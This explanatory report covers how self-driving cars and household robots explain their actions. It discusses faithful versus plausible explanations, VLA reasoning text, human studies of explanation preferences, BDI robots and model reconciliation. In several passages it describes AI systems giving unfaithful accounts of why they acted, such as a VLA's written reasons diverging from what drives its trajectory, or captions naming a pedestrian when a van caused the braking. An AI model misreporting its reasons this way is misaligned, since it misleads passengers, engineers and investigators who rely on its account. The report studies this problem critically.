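# How Self-Driving Cars and Robots Explain Their Actions: Perceived Factors, Goals and Video

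## What does it mean to explain an action by what a machine perceived and wanted?

A self-driving car or robot uses cameras and other sensors to observe its surroundings, then computes what to do next. Some of these machines also explain their actions to people with a sentence, a display or a piece of video. Most methods for producing these explanations come from explainable AI, the research field that tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable. An explanation usually includes something the machine perceived, such as a pedestrian, and the goal of the action, such as avoiding a collision. People explain each other's actions in the same terms, but applying them to machines requires some care because a computer may contain nothing that corresponds to "a pedestrian", let alone to wanting something.

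Take a car that is driving itself down a two-lane street at 30 miles an hour. Ahead is a crosswalk without a traffic light, and a van parked at the kerb hides half of it. As a woman comes round the front of the van, the car brakes to 10 miles an hour and lets her cross. The passenger asks why it slowed. Here are some answers, all of which could be true:

- A pedestrian was stepping out from behind the van.
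- It slowed to avoid hitting her.
- Cars have to yield to people on a crosswalk.
- At its old speed it would have passed within a foot of her, and swerving would have taken it into the oncoming lane.
- The lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, returned a cluster of points beside the van's bumper, and the detection software labelled the cluster "pedestrian".

The pedestrian is a *factor*, meaning something in the scene, as the system perceived it, that influenced the action. If the software had mistaken a rubbish bin for a person, the factor would still have been a pedestrian, and a correct explanation would have named one even though nobody was there. Being in view does not make something a factor. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper describing the chipmaker's driving model, criticises earlier collections of driving explanations for offering causes such as sunny weather and wide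 roads. Its annotators record only what directly affected the decision, and they keep the decision ("yield", meaning to slow or stop for someone who has priority) separate from what prompted it (the pedestrian, her position and her direction of movement).

A *goal* is what an action was meant to achieve, such as avoiding a collision. Saying that the car "wanted" to avoid one can be shorthand for different things. The car may rank its options with a formula that penalizes collisions, or the penalty may have applied only during training, when it shaped the numbers inside a neural network. The line between goals and factors is also partly a matter of convention. NVIDIA's annotators list the car's intended route among the possible causes of a decision, though most people would call it a goal.

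The crosswalk rule needs more caution than the other answers. It explains the braking if something in the system makes the car yield at crosswalks. But someone could also cite it for a car that braked at a shadow, because braking was right either way. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) calls a decision justifiable if one can say why it was good, without necessarily saying how the system computed it.

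The remaining answers concern a rejected alternative and a sensor reading. Few passengers would think to ask for either, though an engineer might want only these. People also differ in which answer they find natural, depending on whether they expect a purpose, a preceding cause, or an account of what would otherwise have happened.

### Faithful and plausible reasons

Suppose a second car encounters the same van and the same woman on the same street. This car has learned to slow whenever a large object hides part of a crosswalk, so it brakes before its software has detected her. A separate program then generates an explanation from the video: "The car slowed because a pedestrian was stepping out." The explanation is wrong, because the car slowed for the van blocking the view of the crosswalk, but the passenger saw the pedestrian and saw the car slow, and has no reason to doubt it.

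If a car slows at a crosswalk because it detects a van, but says it slowed for a pedestrian behind the van, its explanation is *plausible* because a person finds it convincing. It is not *faithful*, because it does not name what produced the action inside the system. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws this distinction for programs that process language, and it applies equally to cars. At the next crosswalk, if there is a van with nobody behind it, the car will slow and the passenger will be puzzled. If there is a pedestrian in plain view and no van, the passenger will expect the car to slow, but the first episode gave no grounds for that expectation.

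A faithful explanation can still be impossible to understand. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) gives the example of a method that accurately explains a model's output, but with long lists of numbers that no human can interpret. A printout of every value in a self-driving car's network at the moment it braked would have the same problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot, even in principle, judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. In their fictional example, a system highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and so do better at their task, although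 the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answer. A test could settle whether an explanation is faithful by changing one thing and checking whether the action changes as the explanation implies. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also calls for evidence of faithfulness from recent methods that describe a language model's internal state in words, because a highly plausible description can still be unfaithful.

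Faithfulness probably has to come in degrees. An explanation short enough to be useful leaves things out, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that no method is likely to meet a strict yes-or-no standard. If a car brakes a little for the van and much more for the woman, "because of the pedestrian" is incomplete, but it is much more faithful than it was for the second car.

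Explanations also differ in where they come from. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) calls an explanation *introspective* if it draws on the internal state of the system that acted. A *rationalisation* justifies the behaviour after the fact and, as the term is used here, comes from a person or machine with no access to what produced the action. The captions that a program wrote for the second car's video are rationalisations, and so is any bystander's account of why a car braked.

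These terms do not correspond exactly to the earlier pair. The captioning program would have written the same sentence about the first car, where it would have been correct by luck. An introspective explanation is more likely to be correct because it draws on the system's internal state, but it can still misreport that state. Similarly, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when designers call a model interpretable by construction, someone still has to verify the claim.

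### Three kinds of system

How far an introspective explanation is even possible depends on what there is inside the car to consult.

Explaining an action by what the machine perceived and wanted is easiest when the software is a chain of separate modules. Perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will go. A planner compares possible actions and chooses a *trajectory*, a path for the next few seconds given as positions in time, and a controller turns this into steering and braking. At the crosswalk, the system stores the woman as an entry in the object list, along with her likely path across the road. It also stores the goals, as a destination and as quantities the planner tries to keep low, such as the risk of a collision or the time lost. The option of driving on at 30 may still be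 stored too, with a bad score. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that errors are easier to trace in such a system.

Explaining an action by what the machine perceived has limits. A car's object list at a busy crosswalk may have thirty entries, and an object's presence on the list does not show that it affected the braking. The perception module is also likely to be a neural network, so "it detected a pedestrian" can explain the planner's choice but leave unclear why the network detected a pedestrian.

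An *end-to-end model* is one neural network trained to turn camera images into driving commands or a trajectory. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues describe such networks as having "no explainable states or labels". Any representation of the woman at the crosswalk is spread over a very large number of internal values, none of which is marked "pedestrian". The network may also receive the destination as an instruction to turn left or right. The goal of not hitting people usually isn't represented separately. It shaped the network during training, through examples of human drivers braking or through rewards in a simulator. The network may not have considered any alternative to braking either, although some of these models generate several trajectories and score them.

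Companies use the phrase "end-to-end" more loosely than this. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov describes it as a way of training that can also be applied to a system made of modules. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its model exchange learned numerical codes, but the model also produces explicit objects, attributes and road elements that engineers can check. These explicit outputs are helpful, but they don't settle why the car acted, because a pedestrian could appear among them and still influence the trajectory through the codes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. If the car slowed because this layer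 rejected a faster plan, the faithful reason is the limit that the plan broke, which can't be found by examining the planner alone.

The newest of the three designs, the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), takes in images and text and outputs actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the goal typically enters such a model as an instruction in ordinary language, such as "turn left at the next intersection". Many VLAs also write *reasoning text*, a few words about the scene and the decision, before they output the action. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes the reasoning text, then outputs a trajectory of 64 points spaced a tenth of a second apart. Each item in this sequence depends on everything before it. At the crosswalk, the text might read, "Slow down to yield to the pedestrian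 emerging from behind the van."

The sentence names the factor in plain words before the car acts, so it is not a rationalisation in the obvious sense. This does not show that the sentence caused the braking. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) examined a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, whose trajectory generator has access to the model's internal record of the images, the prompt and the car's motion, as well as the written reasons. The woman can therefore affect the trajectory through the sentence or directly through the images. The paper also estimated how much each part of the language-and-vision network mattered for writing the reasons and for producing the trajectory. The two rankings largely agreed through layer 21 of the network's 36, then diverged. In the late layers, importance for the reasons was concentrated on text, while importance for the trajectory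 remained spread over images, text and motion.

That means a stated reason may not match the action, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Readers get little warning when it does, because language models are good at producing fluent reasons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the models' explanations of themselves are plausible by default, since training on human writing rewards answers that sound human.

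### Who asks, and what they need

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people with an interest in explanations into road users, developers, regulators and insurers, and car company executives. For the crosswalk, it is more useful to separate the passenger from the pedestrian and leave out the executives.

The passenger needs a short explanation, and "a pedestrian was stepping out" will normally do. Whether it has to be faithful depends on its purpose. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues allow that a rationalisation can help people accept a self-driving car, but hold that it does less for their understanding of what the car will do next. If the explanation is meant only to reassure, the second car's false sentence succeeds. If it is meant to teach the passenger when to rely on the car, as Kuznietsov and colleagues intend,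 the false sentence does harm, especially when it is convincing.

The woman on the crosswalk has a more urgent question, which is whether the car has detected her and will stop. She needs the answer before she takes another step, so even an excellent explanation ten seconds later would not help her.

An engineer wants to know which part to fix. Suppose the car braked too late for a pedestrian. Either the detector found her late, or it found her in time and the planner predicted that she would wait. These faults need different repairs, but "it slowed for a pedestrian" is true in both cases. To tell them apart, the engineer needs the sensor reading, the time of detection and the alternatives that the planner rejected.

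An investigator needs much of the same material, but it must also hold up as evidence about one particular event. Plausible but unfaithful reasons are most dangerous here. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who takes the explanation of a reoffending prediction to be the model's actual reasoning, and suggest this may be the worst case.

This question arose in January 2026 on a street similar to the one in the example, when a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation and recorded that the child had minor injuries. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reported that police, citing preliminary information, said the child had entered the road outside the crosswalk, so the rule about yielding at crosswalks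 may not have applied. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo said its system detected the child as soon as the child emerged and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. This statement gives a factor and an action, but it doesn't explain why the car was doing 17, or whether the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles, all of which NHTSA lists, influenced its speed before the child appeared.

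## How do people explain what a car or robot does?

When a self-driving car brakes at a crosswalk, people watching can usually explain why without knowing anything about its software. They tend to explain it much as they would explain a human driver's braking, and psychologists have studied in some detail how people explain each other's actions.

*People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, by the psychologist Bertram Malle (1997), describes a framework of everyday concepts that guides how people attend to behaviour, explain it and try to control it. How they explain it depends largely on whether they think it was intentional. If they do, they give the person's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires the person acted on. For example, a driver braked because she believed a pedestrian was stepping out and she didn't want to hit him. If they think the behaviour was unintentional, they look for a cause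 instead. They might say that the car lurched because the driver's foot slipped. A passenger who thinks a car decided to brake will therefore want its reason, while one who thinks the brakes jammed will want to know what jammed them.

People often leave out the words "believed" and "wanted" when they explain an action. "A pedestrian was stepping out" sounds like a remark about the street, but it explains why a driver braked only if she noticed the pedestrian. Malle, Knobe and Nelson's *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* contrasts Malle's theory with traditional attribution theory, which sorts explanations into those that cite the person's dispositions and those that cite the situation. Attribution theory would count the pedestrian as part of the situation. In Malle's theory, the pedestrian is part of what the driver believed, and so part of her reason for braking even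 if she was mistaken. Similarly, a perceived factor is part of what a machine detected, and it can explain the machine's action even if the detection was wrong.

Explanations can also cite what gave the agent those reasons. Knobe and Malle give the example of Jessie, who punishes her son for breaking a window. The broken window is her reason. Someone else might say that she punished him because she is a tyrant, which could be true, but Jessie would never have thought "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son." Her character belongs to the causal history of her reason. Similarly, "The company trained it on recordings of cautious drivers" might explain why a self-driving car brakes for anyone near the kerb. An engineer may find this more useful than an explanation that mentions the pedestrian, but it doesn't name anything that the car detected or tried to achieve at the crosswalk.

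De Graaf and Malle applied the theory to machines in a 2017 paper arguing that autonomous systems should explain their actions as people do. Tim Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises their argument that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. This claim about listeners gives designers a reason to phrase explanations as beliefs and goals, but it doesn't establish whether a particular machine has anything inside it that those words describe.

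### What people expect from a robot

If de Graaf and Malle are right, people should expect explanations in more human terms from a robot that looks more like a person. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, tested this with 180 people in the UK. Each person saw a picture of one of three robots and learned that it did household chores. A public database rates the three robots' human likeness out of 100. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has an arm with a gripper, scores about 10, Nao scores 46, and Nadine, the most human-looking robot in the database, scores 97. Participants then read ten of the robot's actions, drawn from a list of 26, and wrote the explanation they would expect for each.

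Kopecka and Such classed an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied a mental capacity, such as knowing, perceiving or wanting something. By this definition, 64% of the explanations for the Toyota robot were anthropomorphic, compared with 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. So people expected human-style explanations even from a machine that looks nothing like a human, and slightly more of them from robots that look more human. The correlation between human likeness and the number of anthropomorphic explanations was 0.18 (p = 0.018). The effect of appearance still needs confirming, because Kopecka and Such call their study exploratory, and they ran about twenty tests on the explanations alone without correcting for that number.

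The high percentages also depend on a broad definition of "anthropomorphic". "The fridge was empty" counted because the robot must have perceived the fridge. This fits Malle's theory, because the sentence gives a belief as a reason. But a person could write it without thinking the robot has a mind, just as they might say that a thermostat turned on the heating because the room was cold.

A complete reason includes a belief and a goal, but people usually mention only one. For example, someone might say that a robot went shopping because the fridge was empty or to keep the household fed, and a listener can infer the belief from the goal or the goal from the belief. When the researchers tested each separately, human likeness had no reliable effect on how often people cited the robot's knowledge, perceptions or desires. But people gave machine-like explanations less often as the robots looked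 more human. They were less likely to mention sensors, scanning or data from other devices, or to say that the user had asked for the action.

Of the 1,888 coded pieces of explanation, only four mentioned the robot's feelings and only two mentioned another action it could have taken. According to Kopecka and Such, Miller holds that every explanation answers the question "why this instead of that?", even if nobody states the alternative. If he is right, their participants almost always left the alternative unstated.

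### Purposes, causes and alternatives on the road

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three modes of explanation for a car's actions. A teleological explanation cites a purpose ("it stopped to let them cross"). A mechanistic explanation cites something that came before ("it stopped because they were crossing"). A counterfactual explanation describes how events could have gone differently.

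The researchers had reason to expect explanations based on purpose to do well. People often predict what a complicated system will do by treating it as something with beliefs and goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Goals are useful for prediction because they stay the same when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will still get home if the usual road is closed, so you can predict where they will end up better from their goal than from their route.

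The researchers made 14 animated videos, each 5 to 15 seconds long, showing traffic from above with one car coloured blue. In one video, the blue car turns right past a building that blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. In another, a ball rolls into the road from behind a truck, and the car brakes sharply before a child appears. Other videos show the car overtaking a driver who is probably looking for parking, or cutting across a highway to reach an exit. The scenarios vary in how much they involve safety, comfort or saving time.

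In the first part of the study, 54 people in the US each watched seven videos. The researchers told them where the blue car was going and asked them to describe what it did, then to respond to three more prompts. The paper gives these examples for the crossing, with the average mark out of five that other people later gave each one.

| Prompt | Instruction to the writer | A high-rated answer, in summary | A low-rated answer |
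|---|---|---|---|
| Teleological | Say why the car did this, and not something else, on the way to its destination | It acted to obey traffic law and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8) | "It just followed the directions" (2.06) |
| Mechanistic | "Explain how the blue car was influenced in the scenario to take these actions" | Two pedestrians were waiting, and the sharp turn also required it to slow (4.78) | "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing" (2) |
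| Counterfactual | "Describe changes to the scenario so that the blue vehicle takes different actions" | With no pedestrians, it could have sped up at once (4.33) | "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking" (2.13) |

After removing unusable answers, the researchers had 986 explanations, not counting the plain descriptions. They then recruited 382 other people, taught them the difference between the modes, and showed each of them one video and 13 explanations of it. These people rated whether each explanation was satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and whether it helped them tell when to trust the car. They also rated how much it was about the car's goals, the actions of other road users, and the road layout or traffic law. The researchers published the 986 explanations and their ratings as a dataset called HEADD.

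Ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail were correlated, so the researchers averaged them into one quality score. Answers to the teleological prompt, which asked for purposes, and the mechanistic prompt, which asked for causes, scored higher than answers to the counterfactual prompt. The differences were small, with coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10 in the statistical model, and teleological answers scored no higher than mechanistic ones. How well someone wrote evidently mattered too, since the best counterfactual answer in the table scored over two points higher than the worst teleological one.

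The more raters thought an explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher they rated its quality. This feature predicted their quality ratings better than any other they judged. The pattern held whichever prompt the writer had answered. The same feature also best predicted whether raters thought an explanation would help them judge when to trust the car, although the choice of prompt had little effect on that rating.

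There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Each rater judged both how purposeful an explanation was and how good it was, so raters who liked an explanation may have scored it higher on both. The researchers also told the writers, but not the raters, where the car was going. An explanation that named the destination gave raters a fact they might not have been able to get from the video, which could account for some of its appeal. A passenger who chose the destination would already know it, so naming it would add nothing.

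People often mentioned purposes even when asked only to describe what the car did, using phrases such as "to let" or "in order to" 38% of the time. That figure may be too high, because the most common phrase was "wait to", and a sentence like "it waited for pedestrians to cross" is arguably still just a description. Raters judged that 73% of the explanations combined at least two modes. For example, one writer said that the car saw the crossing, slowed, and stopped for the pedestrians to cross. A designer who gives only a cause or only a purpose would therefore be explaining the car's actions differently from most people.

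Gyevnar and colleagues also found that people write much the same explanations whether or not they think a computer is driving. Half of the writers saw the blue car called a "self-driving car" throughout, while the other half saw only "car". The wording made no detectable difference to how purposeful or how good raters found the explanations, and the analysis favoured a model with no difference by about 50 to 1. However, the questions about satisfaction, completeness and detail called it a self-driving car for every rater, so the experiment doesn't show how raters would have marked an explanation they believed was about a human driver.

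### Which counterfactuals?

The study's prompt covered only one of the different ways to build a counterfactual, so the study isn't a reason for designers to avoid counterfactual explanations altogether.

A counterfactual explanation can change either the cause or the action. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" changes the cause. It identifies the pedestrians as the factor, but leaves out why the car should stop for them. "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" changes the action, and makes the purpose obvious by naming the bad outcome that stopping avoided. Gyevnar and colleagues make this distinction, and chose a prompt that asks for a change to the scene because such answers are hard to read as statements of purpose. Their result is therefore evidence against counterfactuals that change the cause, but we can conclude little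 from it about those that change the action, which might well have done better.

A few writers changed the action anyway, including one who imagined the car "maybe hitting the people walking". That answer got a low mark, but one short sentence is not enough to judge this form of explanation.

A simpler problem is that the prompt also didn't match the question raters were answering. It asked people to describe changes that would make the car do something else, and told them that the new action need not be a good one. The raters then judged each answer as an explanation of why the car behaved as it did, so an answer could follow the prompt and still explain the car's behavior poorly. In some scenarios, such as slowing for a sharp bend, writers struggled to think of any change that would make a difference. Raters generally preferred longer explanations, and the counterfactual answers were the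 longest on average, at about 25 words, so brevity can't explain their lower ratings.

In earlier experiments, people had the opposite preference. In one by Celar and Byrne (2023), which Gyevnar and colleagues describe, an algorithm judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive legally. Some participants read a counterfactual, such as that the person would have been under the limit after three units of alcohol. Others read that drinking five units had caused the person to be over the limit. The counterfactuals satisfied participants more and made them better at predicting the algorithm's decisions.

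Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the kind of system. An algorithm that checks alcohol levels follows a simple rule and has no goal, so it is most helpful to know the threshold, which a counterfactual provides. A car in traffic looks like an agent with goals, so people want to hear about those goals. This is plausible, but the experiments differ in other ways. The alcohol counterfactual changes one number and has one clear result. At a crosswalk, many things could be changed, and members of the public had to choose one and put it into words. A proper test of the suggestion would compare carefully written counterfactuals of both kinds for the same car.

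### What drivers and onlookers say

Besides asking people to rate the explanations they are given, researchers can study how a professional explains driving. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, recorded an advanced driving instructor as he drove around London and said his thoughts aloud, a technique that British instructors teach. They analysed three hours of video containing 87 stops and 60 lane changes.

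The instructor usually began with an observation (the factor, in this report's terms), giving the type of road user, what it was doing and where it was. When there was a lot going on, he mentioned only what mattered most. He then announced his plan (the intended action), sometimes with the traffic rule behind it. For example, he saw a vehicle on the left with its indicator on and said he would leave space in case it moved out. Once the car was moving steadily again, he made general remarks about the road layout or an interesting building.

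He also used counterfactuals. In an example from the paper, he said that if he had tried to go round a bus, he would have ended up stuck behind another vehicle. This counterfactual changes his own action to show why he rejected it, which is a kind that Gyevnar and colleagues' prompt did not ask for. A single instructor is thin evidence for how drivers in general explain themselves, and people trained in spoken commentary may follow a pattern because they were taught it. Omeiza and colleagues also acknowledge that experts can have difficulty explaining their own actions, so even a driver who describes his thoughts as he has them may not give a faithful account.

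The researchers then built a program to imitate this style. They labelled the road users, traffic lights and planned actions in the videos, and trained a random forest to predict whether the car would stop, go straight on or change lane. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. The program finds the conditions that led to the prediction, keeps the most influential ones, and turns them into a sentence such as "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops", where "ego" is the car whose action the program is explaining. The forest predicted the right action 75% of the time.

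Twenty people with UK driving licences rated the program's sentences for 12 short clips. On average, 14 of the 20 judged the explanations for stopping correct, but only two or three judged those for changing to the right lane correct. One explanation was that the car moved left because its next goal was to move right. The program's counterfactuals list changes to the scene, such as a green light and a clear road, so they don't give a purpose, as the instructor's remark about the bus did. Because the program explains the forest's prediction, even its correct sentences are rationalisations of what the instructor did.

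The instructor's three hours can show a pattern, but not how varied driving explanations are. *X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 16,392 explanations from a collection called BDD-X. Paid annotators watched dashcam clips of human drivers and explained the driving from an instructor's point of view. They had no access to the drivers' thoughts, so these are onlookers' explanations. The explanations are short, averaging about 14 words.

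Zadeh and colleagues used language models to sort the explanations into 32 driving situations, such as obeying traffic signals or dealing with pedestrians. When two experts independently agreed on the situation, the models matched them 91% of the time. When the experts disagreed at first and settled on a label in a meeting, the models matched that label 60% of the time. Some of those cases may have no single right answer, since a driver can change lanes both to merge and to prepare for an exit.

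The words people use depend on the situation. They use "crossing" and "crosswalk" far more in explanations about pedestrians, and mention rain, snow and wipers in explanations about the weather. Sentence structure varies much less. Most explanations follow a few patterns, typically the car and a verb, sometimes followed by a direction or place, a reason, or both, as in "The car stops at the red light" or "The car turns left at the intersection because the light is green." Explanations of sudden hazards tend to give the reason in one short clause, while those of planned manoeuvres are longer.

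The authors conclude that a car could explain itself by filling in a small set of templates, which would be easier to control and check than free text. This seems right as far as wording goes. But their analysis can't show whether onlookers prefer purposes or causes, because it counts both "because the light is green" and "to let the pedestrian cross" as the cause. A filled-in template will also sound just as natural whether the factor comes from the car's software or from a captioning program.

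### What a high rating leaves open

None of these studies tests whether people prefer true explanations. The blue car in Gyevnar and colleagues' study was an animation, so there was no driving software to check the explanations against. Participants explained what they saw, and raters judged whether the explanations made sense. The researchers note that people might have different preferences if they knew more about the AI model driving the car.

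In the earlier example, a car slowed because a van hid part of the crosswalk, but a caption said it had slowed for the pedestrian behind the van. People would probably rate "It slowed to let the pedestrian cross" highly, since it names a purpose and fits the video. They might rate the true explanation, "It slowed because a large object hid part of the crosswalk", lower. A company that asked passengers which explanation they preferred could therefore end up choosing the false one.

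Explaining a car's actions by its purposes can also mislead people. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after an accident, a company could say its car wanted to avoid the pedestrian, as if the car were a person, and so draw attention away from the people who designed it. Even when no one intends to mislead, saying what a car wanted may encourage people to assume that it has other human abilities.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether an explanation helps people predict what a car will do. Celar and Byrne's participants got better at predicting the alcohol algorithm's output, but Gyevnar and colleagues measured only opinions, and say it is still an open question whether purposes help people predict what a self-driving car will do. Kopecka and Such asked only what people expect a robot to say, and note that people may prefer something else, or find something else more useful. A direct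 test would explain what a car did at one crosswalk, then show people another crosswalk with a parked van and nobody behind it, and ask whether the car will slow down.

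## How does a robot with explicit beliefs and goals explain itself?

Programmers give some robots data that corresponds to the words "believed" and "wanted". A robot with the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) design stores a list of beliefs, such as "the dishwasher door is closed", a list of goals, such as getting the cups into the dishwasher, and a library of plans for reaching those goals. A belief here is a database entry, so the word doesn't imply that the robot has a mind.

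In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025), each plan has an event that triggers it, conditions that must hold, and a list of steps. When an event matches the trigger and the robot's beliefs satisfy the conditions, the robot adopts the plan as an intention. A step can be a single action, such as opening a door, or another plan with its own conditions, so the robot is often following several nested plans at once.

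A robot with explicit beliefs and goals can explain an action from its active plan because it used the same information to act. For example, it is opening a door because that is a step in its plan, and it adopted the plan because certain conditions held. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, describe robots that log their past beliefs, goals and actions, so that a program can pick out the relevant ones and give an introspective explanation when someone asks. Choosing what to mention is difficult because the log contains far more than anyone wants to hear.

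### When to explain, and what to include

In Wang and colleagues' example, someone asks a kitchen robot to clear away the used cups on a table by putting them in the dishwasher. Because the table is nearer, the person expects the robot to start there, but it heads for the dishwasher first.

The first algorithm decides whether an action needs explaining. For every action, the robot keeps a set of actions that the user would expect to come next. If its next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set, so that it won't explain the same sequence again. Programmers can fill the sets in advance with actions that usually go together, such as opening a door and going through it. If the sets start out empty, the robot explains everything the first time. It can also keep separate sets for different people, since someone who didn't hear the order may be puzzled by actions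 that make sense to the person who gave it. In the kitchen, going to the table is an expected next action but going to the dishwasher is not, so the robot needs to explain why it is going to the dishwasher.

The second algorithm assembles the content. Suppose the robot's main plan applies when there is a used cup to put away. This plan contains a smaller plan for opening the dishwasher, which applies when the door is closed. The smaller plan has two actions, which are to go to the dishwasher and to open the door.

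1. The robot collects the conditions of the plans that it is following. Here they are that there is a used cup to put away and that the dishwasher door is closed.
2. Starting from the surprising action, it looks ahead for the first action that changes one of these conditions. Going to the dishwasher changes neither. Opening the door does.
3. It returns the conditions, together with the actions up to and including that one.

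In words, the robot's explanation is "There is a used cup to put away and the dishwasher door is closed, so I am going to the dishwasher to open it."

The published algorithms don't quite do this if read literally. According to the text, the second one includes the conditions of the action's own plan, but the formula covers only the plans above it. In this example it would omit the closed door, the one fact the person needs. The first algorithm compares neighbouring actions within a single plan, so it would never check a plan's first step. Both algorithms are easy to fix, and the intention is clear from the text.

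Two features of the design seem more troublesome. Once the robot has explained a sequence of actions, it doesn't explain that sequence again, even if it later has a different reason for it. The second algorithm also returns every condition it collects, so a robot following five nested plans would list the conditions of all five.

Wang and colleagues based the design on a survey of 33 people from academic institutions. Participants saw a picture of a kitchen with a robot and read about unexpected things it did during household tasks. Most or all of them answered questions about at least three of the six scenarios. For each scenario, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated how useful six explanations were.

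Each one-point increase in surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). This interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis used 120 responses from only 33 people and appears to have treated the responses as independent. The published equation implies that about 42% of people who were not surprised at all would still want an explanation, so a robot that explains only its surprising actions would leave some people without an explanation they wanted.

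| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The specific action | 1.53 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The key conditions behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key conditions and a redundant later action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |

Goals may have scored low here, despite the popularity of purposes in explanations of driving, because the person had set the task and already knew the goal. The scores support mentioning the closed door and leaving out most of the rest. Participants rated examples in a questionnaire, so the scores don't show that the algorithms work well for users. Wang and colleagues ran the algorithms in a simulated household and left experiments with real robots to future work.

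### Tracing a belief back to its source

Someone who hears the dishwasher explanation might then ask why the robot believed that the door was closed. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) describes a robot that can answer such questions about objects on a table. Its knowledge consists of facts and logical rules. One rule is that the robot cannot pick up an object that is below another. A second is that putting object A on object B causes A to be on B.

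To explain a belief, the program looks for rules that have the belief as their conclusion. It keeps those whose conditions the robot also believes, then looks for rules that support those conditions, and so on. It stops when it finds no further rule, usually at something the robot observed or did. The same method explains the belief that an action was impossible.

In one simulated scene, a green can stood on a white block, and the robot had to put a pitcher on a red block. It moved the can to the table, put the white block on the can, and then placed the pitcher. Someone could ask why it had not picked up the white block at the start. To answer, the program finds the rule about objects below other objects, then the belief that the white block was below the can, then the observation that supports that belief. The robot answers, "Because I observed the green can on the white block at step 0."

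If a person asks the robot why it didn't pick up the can later on, the robot says that the white block was on the can. If the person then asks why it believed that, the robot answers that it had put the block there earlier. It can give this second answer only if it has the rule about what putting an object down causes, which it had to learn first in the example.

The program uses a slightly different search to explain why the robot did something. It checks the later actions in the plan for a condition that would have blocked one of them. If the action in question removed that condition, the program has found the reason. For example, the robot picked up the can because it had to pick up the white block below it.

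Mota and Sridharan asked the robot 400 questions about real scenes and compared the facts in its answers with the facts they expected. When the robot used rules it had learned from experience, its answers to "why did you do this?" contained 94% of the expected facts, and 94% of the facts it gave were expected. Without those rules, the figures were 65% and 72%. These results show that the program retrieves the right entries from the robot's knowledge, but they don't measure whether those entries were true of the objects on the table.

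### Correcting the listener's model

Both of these robots explain themselves from their own records, regardless of what the listener knows. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this kind of explanation a soliloquy. They argue that people find a plan puzzling when their model of the task differs from the robot's, and that the robot should explain the plan by correcting the difference. A model includes the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost.

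Let R be the robot's model and H the person's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and Cmin(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal in M. If a plan doesn't work at all in M, its cost is infinite. The robot has chosen a plan π that is the best available in its own model, but not in the person's:

C(π, R) = Cmin(R), but C(π, H) > Cmin(H)

An explanation is a set of corrections, all of them true in R, that turns H into a new model H′. It is *complete* if the plan is now the best one there:

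C(π, H′) = Cmin(H′)

A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this. The program finds it by starting from H and trying corrections until the plan is the best one.

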